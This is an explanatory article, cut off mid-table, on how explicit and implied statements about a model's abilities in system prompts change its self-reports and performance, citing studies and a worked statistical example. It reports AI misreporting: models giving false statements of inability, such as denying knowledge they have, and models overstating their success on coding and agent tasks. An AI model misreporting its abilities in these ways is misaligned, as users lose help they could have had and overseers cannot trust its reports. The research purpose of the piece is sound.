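# Explicit and Implied Statements About a Language Model's Own Capabilities

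## What counts as an explicit or an implied statement about a model's abilities

People who deploy a large language model, a program that produces text, often tell it in writing what it can and cannot do. An *explicit capability statement* is a sentence in which the writer states what a model can or cannot do or know, such as "You cannot read French". An *implied constraint* is an unstated limit that a reader could infer from a role, a list of tools, a date or earlier turns of the conversation. Both occur in the hidden instructions behind commercial chatbots, in characters for games and teaching, and in articles about AI systems that later become training data. Either can be true or false of the model, and may or may not affect what the model outputs about itself or how well it performs.

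### How developers train and address a model

A language model starts as a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, which developers train on a vast amount of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write the result as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), which gives the probability of each possible next token given the tokens so far. To produce an answer, the software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. Information about the model's own abilities can affect the answer only through the numbers set during training or the text that precedes the answer.

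Developers then usually *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Fine-tuning helps turn a raw text predictor into a polite assistant, and its effects can extend well beyond what those texts cover. Anthropic reports in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how it wants its Claude models to behave, that training even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on the model's understanding of who Claude is.

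After training, developers influence a model mainly through the *system prompt*, the text they place before the conversation to set the model's role, facts and rules. Willison (2025) goes through a published example in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*. It opens with the model's name, its maker and the current date, then gives product details and rules about tone, safety and the use of lists. When Willison asked the same model "what model are you?" without that prompt, it named Claude and Anthropic but gave no version. A system prompt can also set a *persona*, a character or role for the model to speak as. Shanahan and colleagues explain that a few lines of description are enough because the most plausible continuation of the text is whatever someone who fits the description would say.

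### Why a model has no list of its abilities

A language model has no internal equivalent of the settings page or manual that ordinary software often has. Its competence in French is spread across the network's weights and shows only when it processes French text. The model answers "Can you read French?" by the same next-token calculation it uses for any other question, and the answer may depend as much on what people have written about AI systems in general as on anything specific to this model.

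Models have some self-knowledge, but researchers disagree about whether they have anything like *privileged access*, the philosophers' term for the way a person knows their own hunger, which others must infer from outward signs. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) summarises work by Kadavath and colleagues from 2022, in which larger models were well calibrated when they evaluated their own answers. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which the grasp of functional limits was the weakest part of models' self-awareness. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour across nine evaluations, and the predictions barely correlated with what the models did (r = +0.04). Showing a model the exact test items raised the correlation to +0.24, but asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general"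 gave +0.28.

Those evaluations covered tendencies, such as giving way to pushback, so they apply to skills like reading French only by analogy. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, found that models' explanations of their own answers helped predict their behaviour more than explanations by other models did, even stronger ones. Both results can hold if a model has usable information about particular answers but fairly little about its abilities in general. Willison considers asking models about themselves "mostly a bad idea", and approves of developers who put the facts in the prompt. If he is right, a model probably has little firm information that would contradict a statement in the prompt about its abilities.

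### Four ways to bring up French

Suppose a user gives a letter in French to a model that reads French well, and the system prompt contains one of these sentences.

| Kind | Sentence in the system prompt | What the writer is doing | Fitting response to the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion | "You cannot read French." | Describing the model | Translate it; the description is false |
| Instruction | "Do not read French." | Setting a rule | Leave it, and explain that this service does not handle French |
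| Role request | "Answer as someone who reads no French." | Casting a part | Reply as that character would |
| Implied constraint | "You are a help-desk assistant for English-speaking customers." | Describing a job | Judge whether the job leaves room for it |

In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, the philosopher John Searle writes an utterance as F(p), where p is its content and F is its force, or what the speaker does with that content. In the first three rows, p is roughly the same (the model reads no French) but F differs. Searle borrows an example from Elizabeth Anscombe in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes, so that they leave the store with identical lists. If the detective wrote "bacon" when the man bought pork chops, he can fix the mistake by correcting his list. If the shopper was supposed to buy bacon and came home with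 pork chops, changing his list won't fix the mistake. An assertion works like the detective's list, because it is wrong if it doesn't match the world. An instruction works like the shopper's list, so if a model translates the letter despite being told "Do not read French", the mistake is in what the model did, not in the instruction.

Developers don't have to give reasons for their instructions. Anthropic gives the example of an airline whose prompt forbids discussing current weather. A new employee given this instruction would assume it had a business reason and tell the customer, accurately, that this is something they can't discuss. A model that said "I don't know anything about the weather" would be stating a false inability, which is a claim that it cannot do something it demonstrably can.

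When a user asks a model to play a character, the character's statements are not sincere claims about the model's abilities. Searle (1975), in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, argues that people who make an assertion commit themselves to its truth and to being able to give evidence for it, among other things. A novelist takes on none of these commitments. She only pretends to assert, as someone might pretend to be Nixon at charades rather than to get past the Secret Service. Bergman and Franzén (2022), in *The force of fictional discourse*, set Searle's view against a rival on which fiction calls for readers to make believe. On either view, a model that can read French makes no false report about itself when its character says "I don't read French." The same answer would be a false report if the user stepped out of the game and sincerely asked what the system can do. The limit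 belongs to the character, and Shanahan and colleagues say the underlying system has at least the combined capacities of every character it can produce. Whether a model can hold its performance down to a character's level is a separate, empirical question.

Statements about ability and instructions are easy to confuse in English. "You can't park here" is worded as a statement about ability but means that parking is prohibited, so a developer who types "You cannot read French" may well mean "Don't read French". The Claude 4 prompt also phrases many of its rules as descriptions of what Claude does. One begins "If Claude cannot or will not help the human with something", which treats inability and refusal alike. The prompt's passage on recent events combines three kinds of statement in a few lines. It states that the model's reliable knowledge ends in January 2025, instructs the model to answer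 as a well-informed person from that month would, and tells it neither to confirm nor to deny claims about anything later.

The outputs look alike as well. Someone grading transcripts without the prompts may not be able to tell whether "I'm sorry, I can't read French" is a false self-description, a clumsy refusal or a line of dialogue. Fiction poses a similar difficulty. Searle held that no property of a text identifies it as fiction, because that depends on the author's intentions.

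### How a list comes to imply a limit

The help-desk sentence doesn't mention French, but a reader might still infer a limit from it. Linguists explain this kind of inference with the idea of *implicature*. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) distinguishes what a speaker says, which stays close to the conventional meaning of the words, from what the speaker implicates, which a hearer must suppose to make sense of the remark. Hearers start by assuming that the speaker is cooperating, which includes giving as much information as the exchange requires. Grice calls this requirement the maxim of Quantity.

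Grice's best-known example is a letter of recommendation for a philosophy job. The teacher writes that the candidate's English is excellent and his attendance at tutorials regular, and says nothing else. The reader can infer that the teacher is willing to help, since he wrote the letter, and that he knows the candidate's philosophical work, since he taught him. The teacher also knows that the reader wants to hear about that work. The reader therefore concludes that the teacher thinks the candidate is no good at philosophy but is reluctant to write it.

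A system prompt that says "You can read English, Spanish and German" implies that the model can't read French. The writer presumably knows the model and which languages matter for the job, and would have listed French if it were available. People assume that a speaker who lists some things has listed all the relevant ones. Tool lists and job descriptions invite the same inference, and a model whose prompt lists a tool can fail to answer questions it would otherwise have answered.

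The inference depends on assumptions about the writer, which may be wrong. Grice also describes a man who, asked where a friend lives, replies "Somewhere in the South of France" because he does not know the town. Similarly, a developer who lists three languages may have tested only three. When several explanations fit, Grice notes, the implicature is an open-ended disjunction of them. "English-speaking customers" might suggest that messages will arrive in English, that a different team handles other languages, or that the assistant has no other language. Only the last concerns ability, and it is the least likely. If an English-speaking customer sends a French warranty card, the assistant should probably read it.

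Grice described rational people with a shared purpose. A model trained on their writing may well produce continuations that follow the same pattern, but that needs testing.

A writer can cancel an implicature without self-contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "Some athletes smoke; indeed, all do", where the second half removes the suggestion that some do not. Likewise, "You can read English, Spanish and German. You also read French" is consistent, whereas "You cannot read French. You read French" is a contradiction. Context can also cancel an implicature. Under the heading "Languages in our test suite", the list of three languages no longer implies that the model can't read a fourth. Silva (2023) argues in *Rethinking Implicatures* that conversational implicatures cannot be cancelled at all, but the first pair of sentences about languages is consistent whatever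 one calls the effect of adding the second. A developer can therefore remove an unwanted implied limit by adding a sentence, but has to delete an unwanted assertion, because adding its opposite would make the prompt contradict itself.

### What a statement can limit, and whether it is true

A stated limit can concern a model's access, knowledge or skill. "You have no dictionary tool" is about access to a *tool*, an outside program that the model can call. "You know no French slang coined since 2020" is about knowledge, and "You cannot translate French" is about skill. A developer can make the statement about access true by disconnecting the dictionary. But a prompt cannot delete knowledge or skill from the trained network, so "You cannot translate French" remains false of the example model even if the model follows it.

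Real prompts also contain true limits. The Claude 4 prompt instructs the model to tell unhappy users that it cannot retain or learn from the current conversation. Dates are less clear-cut. Willison noticed that the same prompt gives January 2025 as the end of the model's reliable knowledge, while Anthropic's comparison table gives March as the end of its training data. He guesses that the earlier date keeps the model from answering confidently about two months that the data covers thinly. The sentence in the prompt may be true as worded, because it concerns *reliable* knowledge, but a reader who took January for the end of the training data would be wrong. Grice pointed out that what a speaker says can be true while what the speaker implicates is false, so a prompt made up entirely of true sentences can still suggest a false limit.

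It matters whether a stated limit is true, because a true one can spare users an attempt that would have failed, while a false one, if acted on, deprives them of something that worked.

### Capability, expressed performance and self-report

"Took hold" can refer to a model's capability, its expressed performance or its self-report. *Capability* is what the model can do under the most favourable ordinary prompt. *Expressed performance* is what it does under the prompt being tested, which can fall short of its capability. *Self-report* is what it outputs about its own abilities, knowledge or limits when asked.

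Suppose a model translates 95 of 100 French letters acceptably when simply asked to, but only 70 when the system prompt says "You cannot read French". When asked 100 times under that same system prompt whether it can read French, it says "no" 90 times. Its capability is 95 letters, its expressed performance is 70, and its self-report is wrong 90 times out of 100. Performance and self-report can change independently. A model might deny knowing French and then translate the next letter perfectly, or say it can read French and translate badly. A developer who wants a language-learning game to include a character who is lost in Paris and can't read French needs performance to fall, while a developer who wants customers to get honest answers about the product needs self-report to stay accurate, whatever happens to performance.

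Under this definition, training can change a model's capability because it changes the network, but a prompt cannot, because the most favourable prompt is still available to anyone who wants to use it. The questions are then how much each kind of statement (an assertion, an instruction, a role request or an implied constraint) changes self-report and expressed performance when it appears in a prompt, and whether the same claim also changes capability when it reaches the model through training.

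## How to measure whether a statement changed what a model does

A developer who adds "You cannot read French" to a prompt has to compare the model's performance and self-report with and without the sentence to tell what it changed. If the model mistranslates a third of the letters it is given under either prompt, the sentence didn't cause those errors. If the model's self-report already overstates its French, adding the sentence could make the self-report more accurate.

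### Models overestimate themselves before anyone states a limit

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families to predict their own success at programming. Their first experiment used BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python problems. For each problem, the model gave the probability, as a percentage, that it would solve it in one attempt. The same model tried to solve the problem in a separate conversation. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning in models that have it, because those models could otherwise work out the whole solution before giving a prediction.

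Overconfidence here means the average predicted probability of success minus the share of problems the model solved. Every model was overconfident, even though the prompt included a warning that a failure after a confident prediction would be "a very costly mistake". Most models' predictions still separated easier problems from harder ones to some extent. Their AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen problem the model solved had received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen problem it failed, was above the 0.5 expected from guessing. In the Claude family, overconfidence fell and AUROC rose as general capability increased, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

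In the second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine work contracts in a row. Each contract was for one Python problem and paid $1 for a correct solution but cost $1 for an incorrect one. The researchers drew the problems from 271 that all the models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed, so that the true chance of success was always 50%. They showed each model the results of its earlier contracts, but on the ninth contract every model's average predicted chance of success was still above 50%. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 did earn much more as the contracts went on, mostly because they accepted fewer of them.

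Barkan and colleagues also found that a simple cut-off on the stated probability of success accounted for nearly all of the models' decisions to accept or decline work. Self-reports therefore have some connection to behaviour, at least when the model states the probability and its decision in the same reply. If a false denial in the prompt lowers a model's stated chance of success, the model may well decline work it could have done, although the study did not test such prompts.

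In the third experiment, ten models fixed bugs in real software projects, with up to 70 tool calls per task, and estimated their chances of success after every call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models got to know each task. Reasoning models did no better than the others. The timing of an estimate can evidently affect its size, so comparing prompts fairly requires asking for the estimate at the same point under each prompt.

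Later studies suggest how large the gap between predicted and actual success can be. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, report that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded at only 22% of their tasks. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked three models for a prediction before each of 100 tasks that involve typing commands into a terminal. GLM-5.2 is a large model, and the other two are small enough to run on a consumer device. The last column of the table is the sum of the two before it.

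| Model | Success in one attempt | Overconfidence | Implied average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 points | about 86% |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 points | about 77% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 points | about 80% |

The models' success rates are up to 31 points apart, but their predictions differ by only about 9. On a harder set of tasks, the overconfidence grew to 15, 24 and 41 points because the models' predictions fell less than their success rates did. On one of those tasks, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

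Models can also underrate what they would do. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) showed models about 1,000 requests, some harmless and some about crime or danger, and asked whether they would answer each one. They then sent each request in a new session. For nearly every model, in more than half of the wrong predictions, the model predicted that it would not answer and then, by its own later judgement, did. The benchmark tested willingness rather than skill, but the result means that a model may output some false "I can't help with that" statements even when the prompt states no limit. A developer who counted such statements only after adding a sentence that states a limit would wrongly attribute all of them to that sentence.

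### Whether a self-description is about the model that gives it

Of Blandfort and Pawar's nine evaluations, the one called Capability is the closest to the case of reading French, because it covers how well models do in different exam subjects. The models' predictions about themselves correlated with their real scores at +0.06 when they were given only a description of the situation, and at +0.43 when they saw the exact questions. Asking them the same question about "capable AI agents in general" instead gave +0.40. The average of other models' predictions about *themselves* did better, at +0.62, and the average of other models' actual scores did better still, at +0.83.

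These figures are weaker evidence against self-knowledge than they seem, because different models mostly find the same subjects hard. The researchers estimate that only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation in the Capability scores was specific to a particular model, so almost everything a model could have reported about its own abilities was also true of the other models. The result does show that a model can give a sensible-sounding answer about its abilities without self-knowledge.

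Asking about "you" did change the level of the answers. On six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, such as misuse of tools, predictions about the model itself were 15 percentage points lower than predictions about a generic agent. On Capability, where a high score reflects well on the model, they were higher, which fits the overconfidence in the programming studies. The generic question also helps test a prompt. If "You cannot read French" changes the answer to "Can you read French?" but not to "Can capable AI assistants read French?", the sentence has changed what the model outputs about itself but not about AI systems in general.

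An older paper, *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), seems to support the opposite conclusion. It describes fine-tuning models on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour, with questions such as what the second character of their answer to a given prompt would be. A different model was then trained on the same kind of facts about the first. If training examples were the only source of such knowledge, the two models should have predicted the first one's behaviour about equally well. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. When the models predicted GPT-4o's behaviour, GPT-4o scored 49.4% and Llama 70B scored 36.6%. Binder and colleagues took this as evidence of privileged access.

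But this advantage appeared only after training. Before that, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Even the trained models failed when the answer was long, such as when they had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change their answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", and the training did not consistently improve their results on most other tests of self-knowledge.

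Blandfort and Pawar tried similar training on four models. The models learned to predict the behaviour in question, but the training also changed that behaviour, so the predictions partly described each model as it was before training. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model can learn to report a property of a single answer because the calculation that produces the answer contains that property, whereas no single calculation contains a rate over many situations. Competence in French is such a rate, so the 2024 result probably gives little evidence about whether an ordinary model's "yes, I read French" comes from anything inside it.

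Researchers haven't settled how well models can judge their own knowledge and abilities. Ezra and colleagues had models rank exam questions by how difficult they would find them, and the larger models put about 70% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. Reasoning models did no better than the rest. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*, a preliminary write-up on the forum LessWrong, is more positive. It finds that recent frontier models have some ability to judge how confident they should be in their own knowledge and to act on that judgment, though this varies with the type of question.

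### Running the same questions under four prompts

The baseline differs so much between models that a developer has to measure it for each one. The simplest fair test changes one sentence and keeps everything else the same. Suppose each prompt begins "You are a helpful assistant" and continues with one of these sentences.

| Version | Added sentence |
|---|---|
| Neutral | "You work for a company in Leeds." |
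| Explicit denial | "You are not able to read French." |
| Implied limit | "You can read English, Spanish and German." |
| Explicit affirmation | "You are fully able to read French." |

Each sentence has seven words and is about "you". Without the neutral sentence, a drop in scores under the denial might come from the extra text or from any mention of the model. The implied version is the list of languages from the earlier example. If scores rise well above the neutral level with the affirmation that the model reads French, the neutral score understates the model's capability.

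The test then runs as follows.

1. Collect several hundred short French texts, each with one question in English that has a checkable answer. The model should get most of them right under the neutral prompt, because a question that it always fails can't register a drop.
2. Ask every question under all four prompts, each time in a new conversation with the same settings. Run the neutral prompt twice. Because of random sampling, two identical runs will disagree on some questions, and the amount of disagreement shows how much change to expect from chance.
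3. Collect self-reports in separate conversations. Ask "Can you read French?" many times under each prompt. For a finer measure, show the model each question and ask, as Barkan and colleagues did, how likely it is to answer correctly.
4. Mark each answer as right, wrong or declined. The people or programs doing the marking shouldn't know which prompt produced it.
5. Compare the prompts question by question, since some French texts are much harder than others.

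Step 3 uses separate conversations because a model that has just output "No, I can't read French" still has that sentence in its context when it is given the letter. It may then refuse to be consistent with its earlier answer, in which case the developer would be testing the effect of two denials instead of one.

Self-report and correctness also need separate scores. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know? (2026)*, models prompted to play a character who had never heard of certain items stopped claiming to recognise them, but still rated them above invented counterparts. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints? (2026)*, training raised a model's compliance with a restriction from 4% to 90% but made it worse at reporting the restriction. A single score for whether the limit worked would have hidden both results.

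### What else could make the scores fall

The denial and the affirmation both contain the word "French", while the neutral and implied versions do not. Mentioning something can make it more prominent in the model's calculations regardless of what the sentence says about it, which psychologists call priming. It isn't obvious which direction this would shift the model's behavior. *"Don't Say It!" (2026)* found that, on balance, telling a model not to mention something makes it less likely to do so, contrary to a common worry. It had models play Taboo, a game in which the player describes a word without using certain related words. When the prompt didn't name the forbidden words, between 24.7% and 34.0% of descriptions were acceptable. When it named and banned them, 72.2% were acceptable for the worst model setting and 97.4% for the best. Some violations remained, especially when the researchers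 switched a model's reasoning off.

Those prompts contained an instruction as well as the words, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of mentioning the words. The affirmation in the French test helps with this, because if mentioning French lowered the scores, they should fall under the affirmation as well as the denial. For a stricter check, a developer can add a fifth sentence that mentions French but makes no claim about the model, such as "Some of our customers live in French cities."

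A harder problem is that the model might follow "You are not able to read French" as an instruction rather than treat it as a fact about itself. Counting declined answers separately from wrong ones helps a little. A refusal fits either reading, but a garbled translation suggests that the model tried and did worse. To distinguish the two further, the developer can run all four prompts again with the sentence "Attempt every question, even if you expect to fail." If scores under the denial return to the neutral level, the original drop came from not trying. If they stay low, the model performs worse on French even when told to try. It could still be imitating someone who can't read French, and the developer can't tell from the scores what is happening inside the network.

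The two limits may also differ in strength. "You are not able to read French" is unambiguous, while the list of languages might be incomplete. If the explicit version causes the bigger drop, the cause could be its explicitness or just its greater certainty. To check this, the developer can show each prompt to people, or to a different model, and ask how likely it is that the assistant it describes can read French. Suppose readers put that chance at 3% for the denial and 35% for the list. Changing the list to "The only languages you can read are English, Spanish and German" would lower the second figure, but it would also make the limit nearly explicit. Weakening the denial to "You may not be able to read French" avoids that problem. Perfect matching may be impossible, because a limit is implicit partly because readers can doubt it. The developer should at least report how strong each version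 seemed to readers.

Finally, the exact wording of a statement can affect the result. "Not able to" could have a different effect from "cannot", and a list of three languages could have a different effect from a list of ten. A test with one sentence of each kind compares only those two sentences. To draw conclusions about explicit and implied limits in general, the developer needs several sentences of each kind, and has to check that the difference between the kinds is large compared with the differences within them.

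### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are made up. A developer runs 400 questions, each about a different French text, under the four prompts. In separate conversations, she asks "Can you read French?" 100 times under each prompt.

| Prompt | Right | Wrong | Declined | "No" to "Can you read French?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 368 | 30 | 2 | 0 of 100 |
| Explicit denial | 300 | 36 | 64 | 93 of 100 |
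| Implied limit | 330 | 34 | 36 | 41 of 100 |
| Explicit affirmation | 370 | 29 | 1 | 0 of 100 |

The model gets 92.0% right under the neutral prompt, 75.0% under the denial (a drop of 17.0 points) and 82.5% under the implied limit (a drop of 9.5 points). The affirmation makes almost no difference, so merely mentioning French probably doesn't cause the drops.

Under the denial, the model gets 68 fewer questions right, mostly because it refuses 62 more. The other 6 are wrong answers. When it attempts a question under that prompt, it is right 89% of the time, not far below its neutral score. That comparison could be slightly misleading, because the model may have declined the harder texts. Self-report changed far more than performance did. Under the denial, the model says it can't read French 93 times out of 100, but it still answers three quarters of the test questions correctly.

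To compare the two limits directly, the developer sorts the 400 questions by what happened under each.

| | Right under denial | Not right under denial |
|---|---|---|
| **Right under implied limit** | 275 | 55 |
| **Not right under implied limit** | 25 | 45 |

Only the 80 questions that the model got right under one prompt and wrong under the other help determine which prompt does more damage. It got another 275 right both times and missed 45 both times. If the two prompts were equally harmful, each of the 80 questions would be equally likely to be right under either prompt, so about 40 would be right only under the implied limit, compared with the actual count of 55.

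McNemar's test measures how surprising such a split is. It takes the difference between the two counts, squares it and divides by their sum:

(55 − 25)² / (55 + 25) = 900 / 80 = 11.25

If the prompts were equally harmful, a value this large would turn up in fewer than one in a thousand such experiments. So the gap is unlikely to be chance, but McNemar's statistic doesn't say how big it is. The estimate is (55 − 25) / 400, or 7.5 points, and its standard error, a measure of how much the estimate would vary if the developer drew new questions, is

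√(80 − 30²/400) / 400 ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 points. Going 1.96 standard errors to each side gives a 95% interval of about 3.2 to 11.8 points. If the developer had ignored the pairing and treated the results as coming from two unrelated sets of questions, the interval would have been wider, at about 1.9 to 13.1. With only 100 questions and the same proportions, even the paired interval would run from about −1 to 16, and she couldn't rule out that the two prompts were equally harmful.

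So the developer can conclude that, for this model and questions like these, this denial lowers expressed performance more than this list does. She can't conclude that explicit limits generally have a stronger effect than implied ones, since she tried only one sentence of each. The results also don't show that the model lost any capability, because it still scores 92% with the neutral prompt. Nor do they show that the model "believed" the denial. It would also be expected to produce the 62 extra refusals if it followed the sentence as an instruction, and only the rerun with "Attempt every question" would help distinguish the two explanations.

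The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. If the 400 questions came from 20 letters with 20 questions each, one confusing letter could shift many answers, and the true interval would probably be wider. In that case, the developer should resample whole letters to estimate the uncertainty.

### The nearest published comparison

No study published by October 2026 appears to have tested explicit and implied versions of the same capability limit alongside a neutral sentence and an affirmation. *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus* (Sarapat, Ruangtanusak and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It introduces RoleCapBench, which tests whether models that play a pupil also answer at the pupil's level. The benchmark has 1,568 multiple-choice exam questions, divided equally between elementary school, intermediate school, high school and A-level, the exams that British pupils usually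 take at 18. The researchers gave three small open-weight models six roles, from kindergarten student to university teacher. They measured "above-role accuracy", the share of correct answers to questions that are too advanced for the role. A model that kept to its role would score about 0.25 if it always guessed on such questions, since each has four options, and 0 if it always declined to answer.

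The simplest prompt names only the role, as in "You are a kindergarten student." This is an implied limit, because the model has to infer what such a child can't do. A second version adds a description of the role's abilities. For the kindergarten student, it includes "You do not know formal arithmetic beyond very small numbers" and then lists fractions, algebra and other subjects. A third instructs the model not to use knowledge beyond the role, and a fourth instructs it to return "idk" when a question is beyond the role's capability. A fifth combines the "idk" instruction with a summary of what the role has learned at school.

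| Prompt | Gemma-4-E4B | Qwen3.5-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role only | 0.844 | 0.898 | 0.811 |
| Role and description with denial | 0.830 | 0.873 | 0.808 |
| Role and prohibition | 0.519 | 0.651 | 0.805 |
| Role and "idk" instruction | 0.372 | 0.434 | 0.802 |
| Role, "idk" instruction and school knowledge | 0.555 | 0.696 | 0.815 |

Adding the description of what the model supposedly knew lowered above-role accuracy by only 0.003 to 0.025. The instructions about what to do lowered it much more in Gemma and Qwen, but had almost no effect on OLMo. Adding the summary of school knowledge to the "idk" instruction raised above-role accuracy again in Gemma and Qwen. Perhaps a fuller account of what the pupil knows makes more questions seem like ones the pupil could answer, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

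One transcript shows how a model can treat a role as a request about style. Qwen was given the role of a kindergarten student and asked to find a factor of a fourth-degree polynomial. It wrote in its reasoning that a real child might answer "I don't know", but that "these prompts want the correct solution wrapped in the persona's voice". It then solved the problem and presented the algebra as a puzzle. This is a single case, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal what determined its answer, but the transcript is consistent with the high scores under the role-only prompt.

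RoleCapBench falls short of the four-prompt test, so it supports only limited conclusions. It never gives the denial without the role, so it compares an implied limit with the same limit plus an explicit statement. The description that contains the denial is also longer than the role-only prompt, lists things the pupil *can* do, and asks for short, childlike sentences. Any of these differences could have influenced the small change in accuracy. RoleCapBench has no neutral sentence of matching length and no affirmation, though the models' overall accuracy with no role (0.890 for Gemma, 0.916 for Qwen and 0.859 for OLMo) was within 0.01 of their accuracy with a role.

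Sarapat and colleagues also count "idk" as a wrong answer, so Gemma's drop from 0.844 to 0.372 combines refusals, which the prompt asked for, with failed attempts. The "idk" instruction also lowered Gemma's accuracy on questions that the role *should* be able to answer, from 0.912 to 0.788. The study didn't ask the models what they could do, so it can't show whether the denial changed their self-reports while barely changing their exam results.

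## Stating a limit outright in a prompt

A developer who states a limit outright usually needs a negative word, such as "cannot", "do not" or "never". *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of prompts found in program code, reports that about 31% of the prompts contain at least one instruction about what the model should *not* do, though such instructions make up only 7% of the total. Developers have had reason to doubt that negative wording works, because earlier language models often answered as if the negative word weren't there.

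### Earlier models and the word "not"

In *Beyond Positive Scaling*, Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) built NeQA, a test of 1,718 negated questions with two answer choices each. For example, the choices for "Child does not want?" are "love" and "marriage", and "marriage" counts as correct. They gave a sample of the questions to models of different sizes from four families, including GPT-3. Larger models do better on most tests, but with a plain prompt, three of the four families did worse on this one as the models grew, a pattern called inverse scaling.

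Zhang and colleagues explain this by splitting the task into two skills. The first is answering the question without the "not", which improved steadily with size. The second is telling a negated question from the original, which stayed poor up to a certain size and then improved quickly. A model with only the first skill answers the original question, and on this test that answer is always wrong. In simplified form, let *a* be the share of original questions a model gets right and *d* the chance that it takes the negation into account. Its score on the negated questions is then

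d·a + (1 − d)·(1 − a)

If *d* is 0, a small model with *a* = 0.6 scores 40% and a larger one with *a* = 0.9 scores only 10%. If *d* is 1, the larger model scores 90%. When *d* rises from 0 to 1 as the models in a family get larger, the family's scores follow a U-shaped curve. Better prompts moved the turning point to smaller models. All four families improved with size when the prompt contained worked examples that first answered the question without "not" and then switched to the other option.

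Current models no longer ignore the word "not", but the wording of a rule still affects how well they follow it. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked thirteen models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, to answer short questions in an exact number of words, and they worded this rule in six ways. The table gives the pooled results for eleven of the models, excluding two of Google's Gemini models.

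| Wording of the rule | Answers with the right length |
|---|---|
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words." | 50.1% |
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 49.5% |
| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words." | 46.9% |
| "Never use more or fewer than N words." | 40.8% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than N words." | 39.0% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 28.9% |

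A plain statement of the target seems to matter at least as much as the absence of "not", although the researchers didn't test that explanation directly. The two sentences with double negatives did about as well as the positive one, though they should have done worst if negation itself were the problem. Those three sentences all contain the phrase "exactly N words", and the other three don't. In a second test, on nine of the models, compliance was 54.9% for the original positive sentence, 33.8% for the worst "avoid" sentence, and 36.7% for "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N", which has no negative word and puts the number last. The researchers also found that the direction of the effect could differ for rules about the structure of the output.

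### Why a forbidden word slips out

Unlike the length rule, a ban on a word specifies only what the model should leave out, and it has to name that word. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) studied such bans in a single model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 2,500 prompts that each asked for an easily predicted one-word answer, such as the capital of France. Rana ran each prompt once unchanged and once with an added sentence of the form "Do not use the word 'Paris' anywhere in your answer."

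The pull towards the forbidden word, which Rana calls semantic pressure, is the probability that the model would give that word if nobody had banned it:

P₀ = Σ P(spelling) · P(the word ends there | spelling)

The sum runs over the ways of writing the word, with and without a capital letter or a leading space. The second factor makes "Paris" count but "Parisian" not. With the ban in place, Rana drew 16 answers per prompt and counted those that contained the word. When P₀ was below 0.2, 5% of answers did. The share rose to 14%, 21% and 22% in the next three bands, and to 44% when P₀ was 0.8 or more. The fitted curve is

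P(violation) = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76·P₀))

which gives about 5% at P₀ = 0, 17% at 0.5 and 45% at 1. Individual prompts vary widely around it. The ban still does a good deal of work, since a word that the model would have given at least 80% of the time appears in fewer than half of the answers.

Rana also looked at where in the network the ban succeeds or fails. Each of the model's 28 layers has an *attention* part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a *feed-forward* part, which transforms the result at the current position. Both parts can raise or lower the forbidden word's logit, the score that the software converts into a probability. Most of this effect occurs in the last six layers. In the final layer, the contributions for prompts with a strong pull were as follows.

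| | Attention | Feed-forward |
|---|---|---|
| Model avoided the word | −1.2 | +9.7 |
| Model used the word | −0.8 | +12.4 |

The feed-forward part pushes towards the banned word even when the ban works, while attention pushes weakly against it. When the ban fails, the feed-forward push is stronger and the attention push is weaker, with the feed-forward part accounting for most of the difference. To check that these layers have a causal effect, Rana copied the internal state of a late layer from a run without the ban into a run with it. This raised the word's probability by up to 0.38 where the ban had worked, but lowered it by up to 0.15 where the ban had failed. In the failed cases, the ban had therefore made the late layers push more strongly towards the word.

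Attention fell more heavily on the forbidden word, such as "Paris", than on "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so this imbalance can't be what separates them. Rana's first version lacked the comparison with successes and contained several other errors. The current version reports new runs of every experiment.

With the ban in place, the model's most likely answer contained the word for 624 of the 2,500 prompts. Rana sorts these failures by how the ban affected the word's probability.

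| Effect of the ban | Share of failures |
|---|---|
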